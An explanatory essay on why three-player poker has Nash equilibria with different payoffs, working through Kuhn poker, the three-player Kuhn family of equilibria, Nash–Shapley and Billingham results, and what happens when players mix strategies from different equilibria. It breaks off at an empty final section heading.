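# Why multiplayer poker has many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and what "optimal" then means

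## Poker as a game, and what equilibrium guarantees between two players

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on hands that their opponents cannot see. A player wins the pot either by showing the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else gives up. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do, and game theorists have used poker as a test case since the field began. The field's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

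In two-player poker, where one player wins what the other loses, a player's average result is the same in every Nash equilibrium, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will average at least that much against any opponent. "Optimal play" therefore has one clear meaning. Most poker has more than two players, however, and what optimal play means there is disputed. A three-player game can have many equilibria that give the same player different average results, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined, and no player can make the others follow a chosen one.

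Émile Borel gave poker a chapter in his 1938 book on games of chance, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a section of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), as Ferguson and Ferguson recount in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Poker attracted them because it involves hidden information. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, argue that no other popular game captures the challenge of hidden information as well.

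### A poker game with three cards

Ordinary poker is too large to analyse by hand. Limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size, has about 300 trillion situations that a player can tell apart (Schmid, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn therefore reduced the game to a version small enough for him to find every optimal strategy for both players. This version, now called Kuhn poker, is still the standard small example.

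The deck has three cards, which most later writers call jack, queen and king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card; the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player may also check, and then the higher card wins the pot, for a gain of one chip. If the second player bets instead, the first player can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, and after a call the higher card gains two chips. If the first player bets, the second player has the same choice between folding and calling. The six possible deals and five possible betting sequences give thirty possible plays.

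All thirty plays form a game tree. The tree starts with the deal, each later branching is a decision by one of the players, and each end point gives the chips won and lost. Unlike a chess player, who always knows which point of the tree the game has reached, a poker player holding the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, and has to act the same way in both cases. An *information set* is a group of game situations that the player to move cannot tell apart. Each player in Kuhn poker has six of them, because there are three possible cards and two possible betting histories for each card.

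A *strategy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for everything a player may know when it is their turn. It is a complete plan, covering even situations that may never arise. If every probability must be zero or one, the first player has 27 such plans and the second player has 64. A *strategy profile* is a list of strategies, one for each player.

Once a profile and the odds of the deal are fixed, so is the probability of every play. Suppose the first player always checks a queen and then calls a bet one time in three, while the second player bets a jack one time in three after a check. The play in which the first player gets the queen, the second player gets the jack, and the betting goes check, bet, call has probability 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54. It brings the first player two chips, and so adds 2/54 of a chip to that player's average. Summing such terms over all plays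 gives the expected payoff:

uᵢ(σ) = Σ P(z | σ) · uᵢ(z)

Here σ is the profile, z runs over the end points of the tree, and uᵢ(z) is what player i wins or loses at z. Nearly all results in poker theory are about this average rather than the outcome of a single hand.

In a *zero-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add to zero. Poker is zero-sum if the house takes no fee. A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against the other players' given strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile (one strategy for each player) in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

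### Why bluffing calls for chance

If the first player bets every king and never bets a jack, an opponent with the queen soon works out that a bet means a king, and folds. Once the opponent always folds the queen, the first player does better by bluffing with a jack. Checking the jack loses one chip, while betting it wins one chip against the queen and loses two against the king, for an average loss of half a chip.

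Suppose the first player also bets every jack. When the second player holds a queen, half the bets are now bluffs, so calling breaks even on average, while folding loses a chip. The second player therefore calls with every queen. Bluffing with a jack then loses two chips every time, so the first player stops bluffing and the reasoning starts over.

The circle stops only when the players bluff and call with the right probabilities. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling is three chips better than folding if the bet is a bluff (winning two instead of losing one) and one chip worse if it is not. Calling and folding are therefore equally good when kings are three times as common as jacks among the first player's bets, and the second player then has nothing to exploit. By the same calculation, the second player, who bets every king after a check, must also bet one jack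 in three.

Players randomise so that an opponent who learns their strategy cannot exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses every round to an opponent who anticipates it, while picking each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone. Randomising earns nothing extra against an opponent whose strategy is fixed and known, because there is always a best response that involves no chance, as Schmid notes.

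Not every poker game needs bluffs. Kuhn also solved his game for other bet sizes and found that neither player bluffs once the bet is at least twice the ante. At that size, a bluff loses too much when the opponent holds the king.

### Equal value, interchangeability and the guarantee

Two facts make "optimal" unambiguous in a two-player zero-sum game. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (Murhekar and Sharma, 2023) proves both. The first player's expected payoff is u(x, y) when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The second player's payoff is −u(x, y), so the first player wants u to be large and the second wants it to be small.

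Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two equilibria. In (x₁, y₁) the first player does not gain by switching to x₂, and the second player does not gain by switching to y₂. Hence

u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂).

In (x₂, y₂) the first player does not gain by switching to x₁, nor the second player by switching to y₁. Hence

u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁).

Together, the two lines form a sequence that never decreases and that begins and ends at u(x₂, y₁), so all four numbers in it must be equal. Every equilibrium therefore gives the first player the same payoff v, called the *value* of the game, and gives the second player −v.

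The strategies x₁ and y₂, one from each equilibrium, also form an equilibrium. Against y₂, the first player can earn at most u(x₂, y₂), which equals u(x₁, y₂). Against x₁, the second player cannot bring the first player below u(x₁, y₁), which also equals u(x₁, y₂). So neither player gains by deviating. Equilibria whose strategies can be combined across players in this way are *interchangeable*. Two people who have never met can each pick an equilibrium strategy from a different book and still be playing an equilibrium together.

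The guarantee comes from the same inequalities. Since the second player cannot gain by switching from y₁ when the first player plays x₁, u(x₁, y) is at least v for every strategy y, even one chosen with knowledge of x₁. The first player cannot guarantee more than v, because the opponent can always play y₁, which limits the first player to at most v. So v is the first player's *security level*, the most a player can guarantee in expectation whatever the others do.

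All this supposes that an equilibrium exists and that v is the right number for both sides. Von Neumann settled the matter in 1928 with the minimax theorem:

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y)

Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains the equation in terms of who commits first. On the left side, the first player announces a strategy and the second player chooses the most damaging reply. On the right side, the second player announces and the first player replies. Going last can never hurt, since the reply can take the announcement into account. Surprisingly, it does not help either, provided that the players announce the probabilities of their actions rather than the action itself.

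A modern proof, which Roughgarden gives in full, treats each player's problem as a linear programme, which makes a linear quantity as large or as small as possible subject to linear constraints. The rows of a table are the first player's deterministic plans, the columns are the second player's, and the entries are the first player's expected payoffs. A first player who must commit to a strategy looks for probabilities over the rows that give the largest number v such that the average payoff is at least v in every column. Checking each column is enough, because the opponent always has a deterministic best reply. The second player looks for probabilities over the columns that give the smallest number w such that the first player's average payoff is at most w in every row. The two programmes are duals, so v = w by a standard theorem. Their solutions form an equilibrium, because neither player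 can do better than this common value against the other's solution, and every equilibrium is a pair of such solutions. The proof also gives a practical way to find an equilibrium, because computers solve linear programmes quickly.

### Kuhn's solution

Kuhn worked with such a table. The full version would have 27 rows and 64 columns, but he removed the plans that no sensible player needs, such as calling a bet with the jack or folding the king, which left eight rows and four columns. He solved the smaller table and found one optimal strategy for the second player and infinitely many for the first, each described by a single number α from 0 to 1/3.

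| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player calls after checking | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The entries are probabilities. At α = 0 the first player never opens with a bet, even with the king, and relies on calling later. At α = 1/3 the first player bets every king and a third of the jacks, and after checking a queen calls a bet two-thirds of the time. At the table, the first strategy would look timid and the second aggressive.

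Their average result is the same. Against the second player's strategy in the table, a first player with the jack loses one chip on average whether betting or checking. With the queen the average is −1/3, whether the plan is to check and fold or to check and call. With the king it is 7/6 for a bet and 7/6 for a check. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the value of the game to the first player is

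(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18.

If the second player replies as well as possible, their average result is −1 with the jack, −α with the queen and 7/6 + α with the king. A higher α means a more aggressive first player, against whom the second player loses more with the queen but wins the same amount more with the king. These changes cancel, so the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whichever strategy in the family the first player chooses. The second player doesn't need to know which one it is, because the same reply is optimal against all of them.

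Having many equilibria therefore does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, because each of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantees the same expected payoff. In Kuhn poker, the first player's range of optimal strategies depends on the bet being exactly as large as the ante. Kuhn found that with a somewhat smaller or larger bet, the first player has only one optimal strategy, but the guarantee still holds.

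With a value of −1/18, an equilibrium strategy limits the first player's average loss to 1/18 per hand but does not guarantee breaking even. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first. If the players alternate seats, the disadvantage evens out, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in both seats cannot lose on average. Brown and Sandholm call equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games unbeatable in this sense.

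### What the guarantee leaves out

Not losing is a weaker aim than winning as much as possible, and the difference in winnings can be large even in a game as small as Kuhn poker. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates exactly what equilibrium play and a best response would each earn in this game against a set of deliberately bad opponents. One of them is the "nit", a poker term for a player who puts in money only with a very strong hand. This one bets and calls with the king and otherwise checks or folds. Over both seats, the equilibrium strategy wins nothing from the nit, while a best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand.

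That result follows from the kind of mistakes the nit makes. The nit never bluffs with the jack and never calls with the queen, but against the equilibrium strategy, a player does equally well by bluffing or not with the jack, and by calling or folding with the queen. The nit's frequencies are badly wrong, but they don't change the result against that strategy. To profit from them, the opponent has to stop playing the equilibrium and instead bluff with every jack and fold to every bet unless holding the king.

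Equilibrium play does beat opponents who make outright errors, but it wins less than a best response would. Murgoci and colleagues include a player who never bets and folds to every bet, even with the king. A best response bets every hand and wins one chip each time, while their equilibrium strategy wins an average of 0.144. They report using α = 1/3, but 0.144 is the result for α = 0.1. The average would be 0.222 at α = 1/3 and 0.111 at α = 0. All the strategies in Kuhn's family have the same guarantee, but against this opponent the most aggressive earns twice as much as the least aggressive.

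Brown and Sandholm point out that a player who leaves the equilibrium to exploit a weakness usually becomes exploitable in turn, and that the opponent can change strategy at any moment. For example, folding everything but the king works against the nit, whose bets always mean a king, but it gives any other opponent a reason to bet constantly. Whether the extra winnings justify the risk depends on how much the player knows about the opponent. With two players, at least, the equilibrium strategy is a well-defined safe alternative, and its value is known in advance.

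The proof that all equilibria have the same value depends on there being only two players. The second player cannot gain by switching from y₁ to y₂, and since anything the second player loses goes to the first, the switch cannot reduce the first player's winnings. With three players, the loss could go to either of the other two, so this step fails even though the payoffs still add to zero. Being zero-sum is a weak restriction on a three-player game. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) observes that any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and absorbs whatever the other two win or lose between them. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players, but this leaves open whether every equilibrium of a three-player game has the same payoffs,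 whether strategies from different equilibria can be combined, and whether an equilibrium strategy still protects the player who uses it.

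## Why three-player poker has equilibria with different payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, if a player changes strategy and their own payoff stays the same, their opponent's payoff stays the same too. With three players, only the sum of the two opponents' payoffs has to stay the same. A player can therefore be indifferent between two strategies that divide this sum differently between the opponents.

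Indifference is common in poker, since a player who bluffs only some of the time must do equally well by checking. Suppose that (σ₁, σ₂, σ₃) is an equilibrium and that the second player has another best response, τ₂. Switching from σ₂ to τ₂ leaves u₂ unchanged, so

u₁(σ₁, τ₂, σ₃) + u₃(σ₁, τ₂, σ₃) = u₁(σ₁, σ₂, σ₃) + u₃(σ₁, σ₂, σ₃).

The switch may still lower the first player's payoff, as long as it raises the third player's by the same amount. If σ₁ and σ₃ remain best responses after the switch, then (σ₁, τ₂, σ₃) is also an equilibrium, with different payoffs for the first and third players.

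When the second player switches strategies, the first and third players' strategies often stop being best responses. These two players randomise because the second player's frequencies make them indifferent also, so changing those frequencies usually gives them a reason to change their strategies. To reach another equilibrium, the second player generally has to change several frequencies together, in the right proportion.

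### Adding a third player to a two-player game

A simple construction shows that zero-sum payoffs do not prevent this. Battle of the Sexes is a standard two-player game that is not zero-sum. Ann and Bob want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the opera and Bob prefers a football match. At the opera together, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1. At the match together, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. Now add a dummy player, Carol, who pays whatever Ann and Bob receive. The payoffs of Ann, Bob and Carol, in that order, always add to zero:

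| | Bob: opera | Bob: football |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: opera | 2, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ann: football | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −3 |

Since Carol has nothing to decide, the equilibria are those of the original game. In one, Ann and Bob both go to the opera, and in another, they both go to the match. In a third, Ann chooses the opera two-thirds of the time and Bob chooses it one-third of the time, so they often miss each other. They average 2/3 each, and Carol averages −4/3. No two of these equilibria give all three players the same payoffs.

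The same construction works for any two-player game, so three-player zero-sum games can have every complication that two-player games have when interests partly coincide. But this construction doesn't show that poker has these complications. Unlike Carol, every poker player makes decisions, and two poker players may have no way to gain together as Ann and Bob do by meeting. Finding out whether poker has equilibria with different payoffs requires solving a three-player poker game.

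### Three-player Kuhn poker

*A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a family of equilibria for a game that extends Kuhn's by one card and one player. The deck has a jack, a queen, a king and an ace, with the ace highest. As in Kuhn's game, the ante and the bet are one chip each, and one card stays hidden. Once somebody bets, each of the others in turn can only call or fold. If everyone checks, the highest card wins the three-chip pot, for a gain of two. After a bet and at least one call, the highest card among the players still in the hand wins. Suppose the players hold the queen, the king and the ace in that order. The first two check, the third bets, the first folds and the second calls. The third player then gains three chips, the first loses one and the second loses two.

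The three-player game has 24 equally likely deals and 13 possible betting sequences, giving 312 possible plays, compared with 30 in the two-player game. Each player can face four betting situations: nobody has bet yet, somebody has just bet, somebody has bet and the other opponent has folded, or somebody has bet and the other opponent has called. With four possible cards, each player has 16 information sets, each with two possible actions, so a complete strategy profile for all three players consists of 48 probabilities.

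Simple reasoning settles 21 of the 48. A player never calls a bet with the jack, which cannot win a showdown, and always calls with the ace, which cannot lose. A player with the queen never calls after a bet and a call, because at least one of the two opponents must have a higher card. These rules hold in every equilibrium, except at information sets that the players never reach. A player can do anything at those sets without affecting the result, provided that the choice does not give an opponent a reason to reach them.

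That left 27 probabilities. Szafron and colleagues found a pattern in approximate solutions that a self-play algorithm had produced from different random starting points. They then proved that every strategy profile that fits the pattern is an equilibrium.

In all these equilibria the first player never opens with a bet, even with the ace. If the first two players check, the third bets every ace and also bluffs with weak cards. The third player's probabilities of bluffing with the jack and with the queen always add to 1/2, and the split between the two cards divides the equilibria into three sub-families:

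| Third player's bluffs after two checks | Second player's bluffs after one check | The frequency b |
|---|---|---|
| Queen only | Queen at least as often as jack | Bluffing with the queen |
| Both cards | Queen and jack equally often | Bluffing with either card |
| Jack only | Jack at least as often as queen | Bluffing with the jack |

The frequency b, which the second player controls, can take values from 0 to 1/4. Each sub-family has four or five probabilities that can vary independently within limits. Two of them concern replies to an opening bet by the first player, which never comes. The simplest equilibria are those in which neither the second nor the third player bluffs with the jack:

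| Decision | Jack | Queen | King | Ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player bets after a check | 0 | b | 0 | 2b |
| Third player bets after two checks | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third player calls the second player's bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First player calls the second player's bet after the third folds | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| First player calls the third player's bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
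| Second player calls the third player's bet after the first folds | 0 | 0 | 1/2 + b | 1 |

After a bet and a call, only the ace calls. If the first player did open with a bet, the second and third players would have to call with the king often enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Their probabilities of calling with the king must add up to at least 1/2 and at most 1/2 + b.

The expected payoffs per hand, in chips, depend only on b, and the same formulas hold in all three sub-families:

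u₁ = −(1/2 + b)/24, u₂ = −1/48, u₃ = (1 + b)/24.

| Second player's bluffing frequency | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | −1/48 | −1/48 | 1/24 |
| b = 1/4 | −1/32 | −1/48 | 5/96 |

Over a hundred hands, the first player loses about 2.1 chips on average when b is 0 and about 3.1 when b is 1/4. The third player wins about 4.2 when b is 0 and 5.2 when b is 1/4. The second player loses about 2.1 whatever the value of b. The first player follows the same strategy in every equilibrium of the family, so the one-chip difference comes entirely from the other players' strategies. In two-player Kuhn poker, one player can also choose from a range of equilibrium strategies, but the choice never changes either player's payoff.

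### Why the second player's bluffs cost the first and pay the third

The payoffs differ mostly because of how the second player plays the ace. The simplest equilibria, in which nobody bluffs with a jack, illustrate this. The second player holds the ace in six of the 24 deals and wins at least the opponents' two antes each time. The second player wins more only if an opponent puts in another chip.

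If the second player checks the ace, the third player loses an extra chip by bluffing with a queen. The third player holds the queen in two of the six deals and bluffs half the time, so checking earns the second player an expected total of one extra chip over the six deals. Betting the ace earns the same amount from the first player, who holds the king in two of the six deals and calls with it half the time. The second player is therefore indifferent between checking and betting, but the choice matters to the opponents because it determines which of them loses the chip.

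The second player cannot bet more aces and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the second player bets, the third folds, and the first holds a king. Calling is four chips better than folding if the bet is a bluff (winning three instead of losing one) and one chip worse if the second player has the ace. The second player holds the ace in two of the deals that lead to this situation and the queen in one, so the first player is indifferent when the second player bets aces exactly twice as often as queens. If the second player bet a higher proportion of aces, the first player would fold every king and the aces would earn nothing extra, while with a lower proportion the first player would always call and bluffing would lose money.

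The bluffs themselves move chips in the opposite direction. Over the six deals in which the second player holds the queen, betting and checking cost the second player the same, but betting leaves the first player one chip better off and the third player one chip worse off. The third player loses mainly by folding a king that would have won the pot after three checks. Raising b by some amount moves that amount from the third player to the first through the bluffs, and twice as much from the first to the third through the extra ace bets that the bluffs allow. Over 24 deals, the first player loses b on balance and the third gains b, as in the formulas.

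This also explains why the second player calls with the king more often as b rises, from 1/2 of the time when b is 0 to 3/4 when b is 1/4. When the second player bets more aces immediately, they are less likely to hold an ace after checking, which would make bluffing more profitable for the third player. The additional calls offset that gain. The second player loses nothing on average by making them, because the third player bluffs just often enough for a call with the king to break even.

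### How the proof works

To show that no player can gain by deviating, Szafron and colleagues first wrote each player's expected payoff as a formula in all 48 probabilities. The first player's formula has 333 terms, and the other two players' formulas have 457 each. They then fixed the 21 probabilities that can be determined by simple reasoning, which reduced the formulas to between 134 and 167 terms each.

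The formulas are linear in each probability taken separately. If x is one of player i's probabilities and everything else stays fixed, the payoff has the form uᵢ = yx + z. The slope y, which is the partial derivative ∂uᵢ/∂x, shows whether the player gains by changing x. There is no gain in three cases:

- x = 0 and the slope is zero or negative;
- x = 1 and the slope is zero or positive;
- x lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the slope is zero.

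The second player's payoff shows how this works. When the first and third players follow the simplest equilibrium strategies, it is

u₂ = [−1 − 4q(1 − b) − 5k − r(1 − k)]/48.

Here b and k are the second player's probabilities of betting the queen and the king after a check. The second player calls the third player's bet with a queen with probability q after the first player has folded, and calls with a king with probability r after a bet and a call. Raising q, k or r never increases the second player's payoff, so the second player does best by setting all three to zero, which leaves a payoff of −1/48. Once q is zero, b no longer affects the payoff, and the probabilities of betting the jack and the ace do not appear in the formula. The second player can therefore choose b and these two probabilities freely, within the limits set by the other players' incentives.

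One of those limits is that b cannot exceed 1/4. When the third player bets after two checks, the first player folds the king. The slope of u₁ with respect to the probability of calling instead is (4b − 1)/48, which is negative when b is below 1/4 and positive when it is above. If the second player bluffed more than a quarter of the time, the first player would therefore gain by calling, partly because the second player would bet so many aces that they would rarely hold one after checking. This limits the transfer from the first player to the third.

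A player might gain only by changing two probabilities together, which checking slopes one at a time would miss. This can happen when both probabilities are for decisions with the same card, but not when they are for different cards, since a player holds only one card. The proof covers the same-card cases by starting with the later decision. For example, it shows that the first player never gains by calling with a queen, however often that player opens with a bet. It then sets the probability of those calls to zero and checks the slope for the opening bet.

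### Equilibria outside the family

The proof shows that every profile in the family is an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out equilibria outside the family. Szafron and colleagues left open whether any exist, and in 2018 *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* still said there might be some.

The known equilibria outside this family add no new payoffs. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, computed one in which the second player never bets and the payoffs are those for b = 0. It differs from the family only in who would call with a king if the second player did bet. In the family, the first player would call half the time and the third player would fold, while in Ganzfried's equilibrium these roles are reversed. Ganzfried describes the third player's decision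 as a reply to a bet by the first player, but the parameter cited is the one for a bet by the second. It must be the second player's bet for this to be an equilibrium, because the second player would gain by bluffing if neither opponent ever called with a king.

Ganzfried also ran an established solver from the Gambit software package on the same game. It returned approximate payoffs of −0.0276, −0.0208 and 0.0484, which correspond to b = 0.16 in the 2013 family. The first player loses a third more in one program's solution than in the other's. Exact solvers have since become faster. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports solving the full game in under 17 seconds, without first removing the obviously bad actions. But such a program stops when it has found one equilibrium, so it does not show whether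 others with different payoffs exist.

### Earlier three-player games

Game theorists knew of the effect long before 2013. Nash and Shapley's *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, published in 1950 in the same volume as Kuhn's paper, analyses a game with only two kinds of card, High and Low. The deck is so large that each player is equally likely to get either, whatever the others hold. Each player antes an amount a and may then bet an amount b (here a bet size, not a frequency). The others call or fold. Players with equal cards split the pot, and if nobody bets, everyone takes back their ante.

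Nash and Shapley said that such a game has a *value* if each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Their game has a value whenever the ante is no larger than the bet, because it then has only one equilibrium. With an ante equal to the bet, the payoffs are −0.0735a, −0.0479a and 0.1214a. A game with more than two players can therefore have equilibria with different payoffs, but it doesn't have to. Their game also has a value when the ante is more than four times the bet. Every player can then ensure a payoff of zero by betting on every hand, so nobody can expect to win.

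Between these two cases, Nash and Shapley found ratios at which the game has no value. When the ante is about 1.0376 times the bet, there is a continuous range of equilibria. At one end, the second player bets about 84% of High cards after a pass and bluffs with 4.9% of Low cards. At the other end, the second player bets every High card and bluffs with 6.2% of Low cards. Across the range, the first player's payoff falls from −0.0755a to −0.0826a and the third player's rises from 0.1230a to 0.1301a, while the second player's stays at −0.0475a. Nash and Shapley remark that the second player's payoff "necessarily" stays constant. Only the second player's strategy varies along the range, so if that player could gain by moving along it, the starting point would not have been an equilibrium. As in three-player Kuhn poker, when the second player bets more strong hands and more bluffs, money moves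 from the first player to the third.

At slightly higher antes, up to about 1.126 times the bet, the game has many equilibria that all seem to give the same payoffs, but combining strategies from different equilibria does not always produce another equilibrium. When the ante is 1.0376 times the bet, strategies from different equilibria can be combined to form an equilibrium, but the payoffs differ. With two players, equal payoffs and interchangeable strategies always occur together. Nash and Shapley concluded that with three players either can occur without the other.

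According to Szafron and colleagues, Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman later deliberately constructed a three-player end-game in their book *The Mathematics of Poker* (2006) in which one player could move money between the two opponents while remaining in equilibrium. Three-player Kuhn poker showed that ordinary rules can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

### Several separate equilibria

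In the examples so far, equilibria with different payoffs form a continuous range. The mathematician John Billingham found in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2018) that three-player poker can also have several separate equilibria. He studied a game in which the first two players must check, so only the third can bet. He varied the size of the pot and kept the bet at one chip.

At a pot of exactly five chips, the third player can move money between the other two. In equilibrium, the third player's probabilities of bluffing with the jack and with the queen can sum to any t from 1/3 to 2/5, and the three players' payoffs are, in order, −t/8, t/8 − 1/12 and 1/12. The first player folds a king to a bet, and the second player always calls with one. When the third player bluffs more, the first player therefore loses more pots that the king would have won, and the second player wins more of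 the third player's chips by calling. The first two players both get −1/24 when t is 1/3, but −1/20 and −1/30 when t is 2/5. At pots of about 6.77 chips or more, the first player can move money from the second player to the third by sometimes calling with a queen. Billingham notes that in repeated play, two players in an alliance could use such choices to help each other.

Billingham then simplified the game until each player had only one decision. The third player always bets the ace, never bets the king or queen, and decides how often to bluff with the jack. The first player decides how often to call with the king, and the second player, who must always call with the king, decides how often to call with the queen. Above a pot of about 6.77 chips, this game has exactly three equilibria. His formulas give the following results for a pot of nine chips:

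| Who makes the optional calls | Third player bluffs | First player calls with king | Second player calls with queen | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player | 1/5 | 0 | 2/5 | −0.058, −0.058, 0.117 |
| First player | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 | −0.065, −0.052, 0.117 |
| Both | 2/9 | 2/11 | 4/15 | −0.065, −0.054, 0.119 |

The first two players must between them call often enough to stop the third from always bluffing. Each does better when the other does more of this calling, and loses least when the other makes all the optional calls. The players can't move gradually from one equilibrium to another, because at every strategy profile in between, someone has a reason to deviate. If each player follows the strategy from their own favourite equilibrium, the combined strategies are not an equilibrium. Ann and Bob have a similar conflict, although they at least both want to meet.

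*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) analyzes a game in which all three players can bet, but anyone with the jack must check and fold. A computer checked 4,374 combinations of conditions and found every equilibrium for every pot of at least two chips. The game has three separate equilibria at each pot size within three ranges, including about 3.90 to 4 chips and about 4.31 to 4.41 chips.

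With a pot of three chips, as in ordinary three-player Kuhn poker, this game has the same range of equilibrium payoffs as the 2013 family: −(1/2 + b)/24, −1/48 and (1 + b)/24, with b from 0 to 1/4. The search was exhaustive, so no other equilibrium payoffs exist at that pot size, at least when nobody can bluff with a jack. The ordinary game is therefore less likely to have equilibrium payoffs outside the known range, though it still could.

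The three-chip pot is a special case. With a pot of P chips, the first player must call with the king (2P − 4)/(P + 1) of the time to make the second player indifferent about bluffing. The third player must bluff with 2/(P + 1) of queens to make an opponent with the king indifferent about calling. At P = 3 both fractions are 1/2, so the second player earns as much by betting the ace and sometimes being called by the first player as by checking it and sometimes facing a bluff from the third. At a slightly smaller pot, checking the ace earns more, so the second player never bets and the range of payoffs disappears.

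### From small games to Texas hold'em

The ordinary four-card game behaves similarly. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, calculated its equilibria numerically for many pot sizes and found four, including three chips, that allow a range of equilibrium payoffs. Near a pot of 4.1 chips, the game also has separate equilibria with almost identical payoffs. Billingham followed one connected curve of equilibria as the pot size changed and did not look for equilibria off that curve.

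Games with larger decks have more equilibria. Billingham found up to five at once with five cards and up to 24 with nine cards, when the pot is near 7.5 chips. The equilibria also differ more in payoff with five cards than with four, but their payoffs move closer together with still larger decks. At 26 cards, the most Billingham's computer could handle, the equilibria are still complicated but give the players similar payoffs.

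All of these games have a single betting round, one bet size and no raises. Szafron and colleagues count about 500 quadrillion information sets in three-player limit Texas hold'em, and nobody has found an exact equilibrium for it, let alone two with different payoffs. Exact equilibria are also harder to find with three players than with two, because linear programming no longer works and no fast general method is known.

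The claim that hold'em has equilibria with different payoffs is therefore an extrapolation from small games. It is reasonable because the mechanism requires only a player who is indifferent between two strategies and opponents who have no reason to react when that player switches, and a larger game has many more decisions where this could happen. The size of the differences is much harder to predict. In three-player Kuhn poker, the choice of equilibrium can increase the first player's average loss by half, but that result depends on a pot of exactly three chips, and Billingham's results for larger decks suggest that the differences may shrink as the number of possible hands grows.

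## What happens when players choose their equilibria separately

A player who uses a computed equilibrium in a three-player game can play only one of its three strategies. By definition, that strategy is a best response if the other two players use the strategies that go with it. But the definition doesn't imply that they will, and the player can't make them.

When a player chooses an equilibrium strategy, the other two may be following a different equilibrium that pays that player less. The three players' strategies may also come from different equilibria and not form an equilibrium together. Either problem can occur without the other, as Nash and Shapley's card game showed.

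Players who choose different equilibria can do much worse than they would in a poor equilibrium. If Ann goes to the opera and Bob to the football match, each following the equilibrium they prefer, both get nothing. If they instead lost 100 each by missing each other, the two equilibria in which they meet would still be equilibria with the same payoffs. Schmid makes the general point that players who pick different equilibria can end up with an arbitrarily bad result. In a zero-sum game, though, somebody always gains what the others lose. In the original game, Carol saves three when Ann and Bob miss each other.

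### A mismatch in three-player Kuhn poker

Szafron and colleagues give an example in which all three players follow strategies from the known family of equilibria, but not from the same equilibrium. The second player's strategy comes from an equilibrium in which the third player bluffs only with the jack. If the third player bets after two checks and the first player folds, the second player calls with a queen one time in eight. A queen beats only a jack, so the call wins only if the third player is bluffing with the jack. In the second player's equilibrium, the third player bluffs with half of all jacks, just enough for these calls to break even.

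But the third player is following an equilibrium in which they bluff only with the queen. When the second player holds the queen, the third player bets only with the ace, so every call loses an extra chip. The second player holds the queen and the third holds the ace in two of the 24 deals. Calling an eighth of the time therefore loses 2 × 1/8 = 1/4 of a chip over the 24 deals, or 1/96 of a chip per hand.

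| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria in the family | −1/32 to −1/48 | −1/48 | 1/24 to 5/96 |
| Mismatched strategies | −1/48 | −1/32 | 5/96 |

The second player loses 50% more than in any equilibrium of the family, and could recover the extra 1/96 by never calling with the queen.

The first player could gain even more by betting every jack and queen, although Szafron and colleagues don't mention it. In equilibrium, the second and third players' probabilities of calling an opening bet with the king add up to at least 1/2, but here they are 0 and 1/4. A first player who checks a jack or a queen loses one chip every time, or six chips over the six deals with that card. Betting would lose only five. Betting both cards would therefore gain two chips over the 24 deals and turn an average loss of 1/48 into an average win of 1/16. As long as the first player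 keeps checking, nobody notices that the other two call too rarely with the king.

If all three players choose equilibria from the family, the payoff formulas in the proof imply that, whatever the combination, the first and third players' payoffs stay within their equilibrium ranges and the second player never loses more than 1/32. Szafron and colleagues advise the second player to bluff equally often with the jack and the queen. No equilibrium of that kind includes calls with the queen, so the second player's average payoff stays at −1/48. But this protection works only if the opponents also choose from the family, which a first player who opens with bluffs does not do.

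### The Lemonade Stand Game

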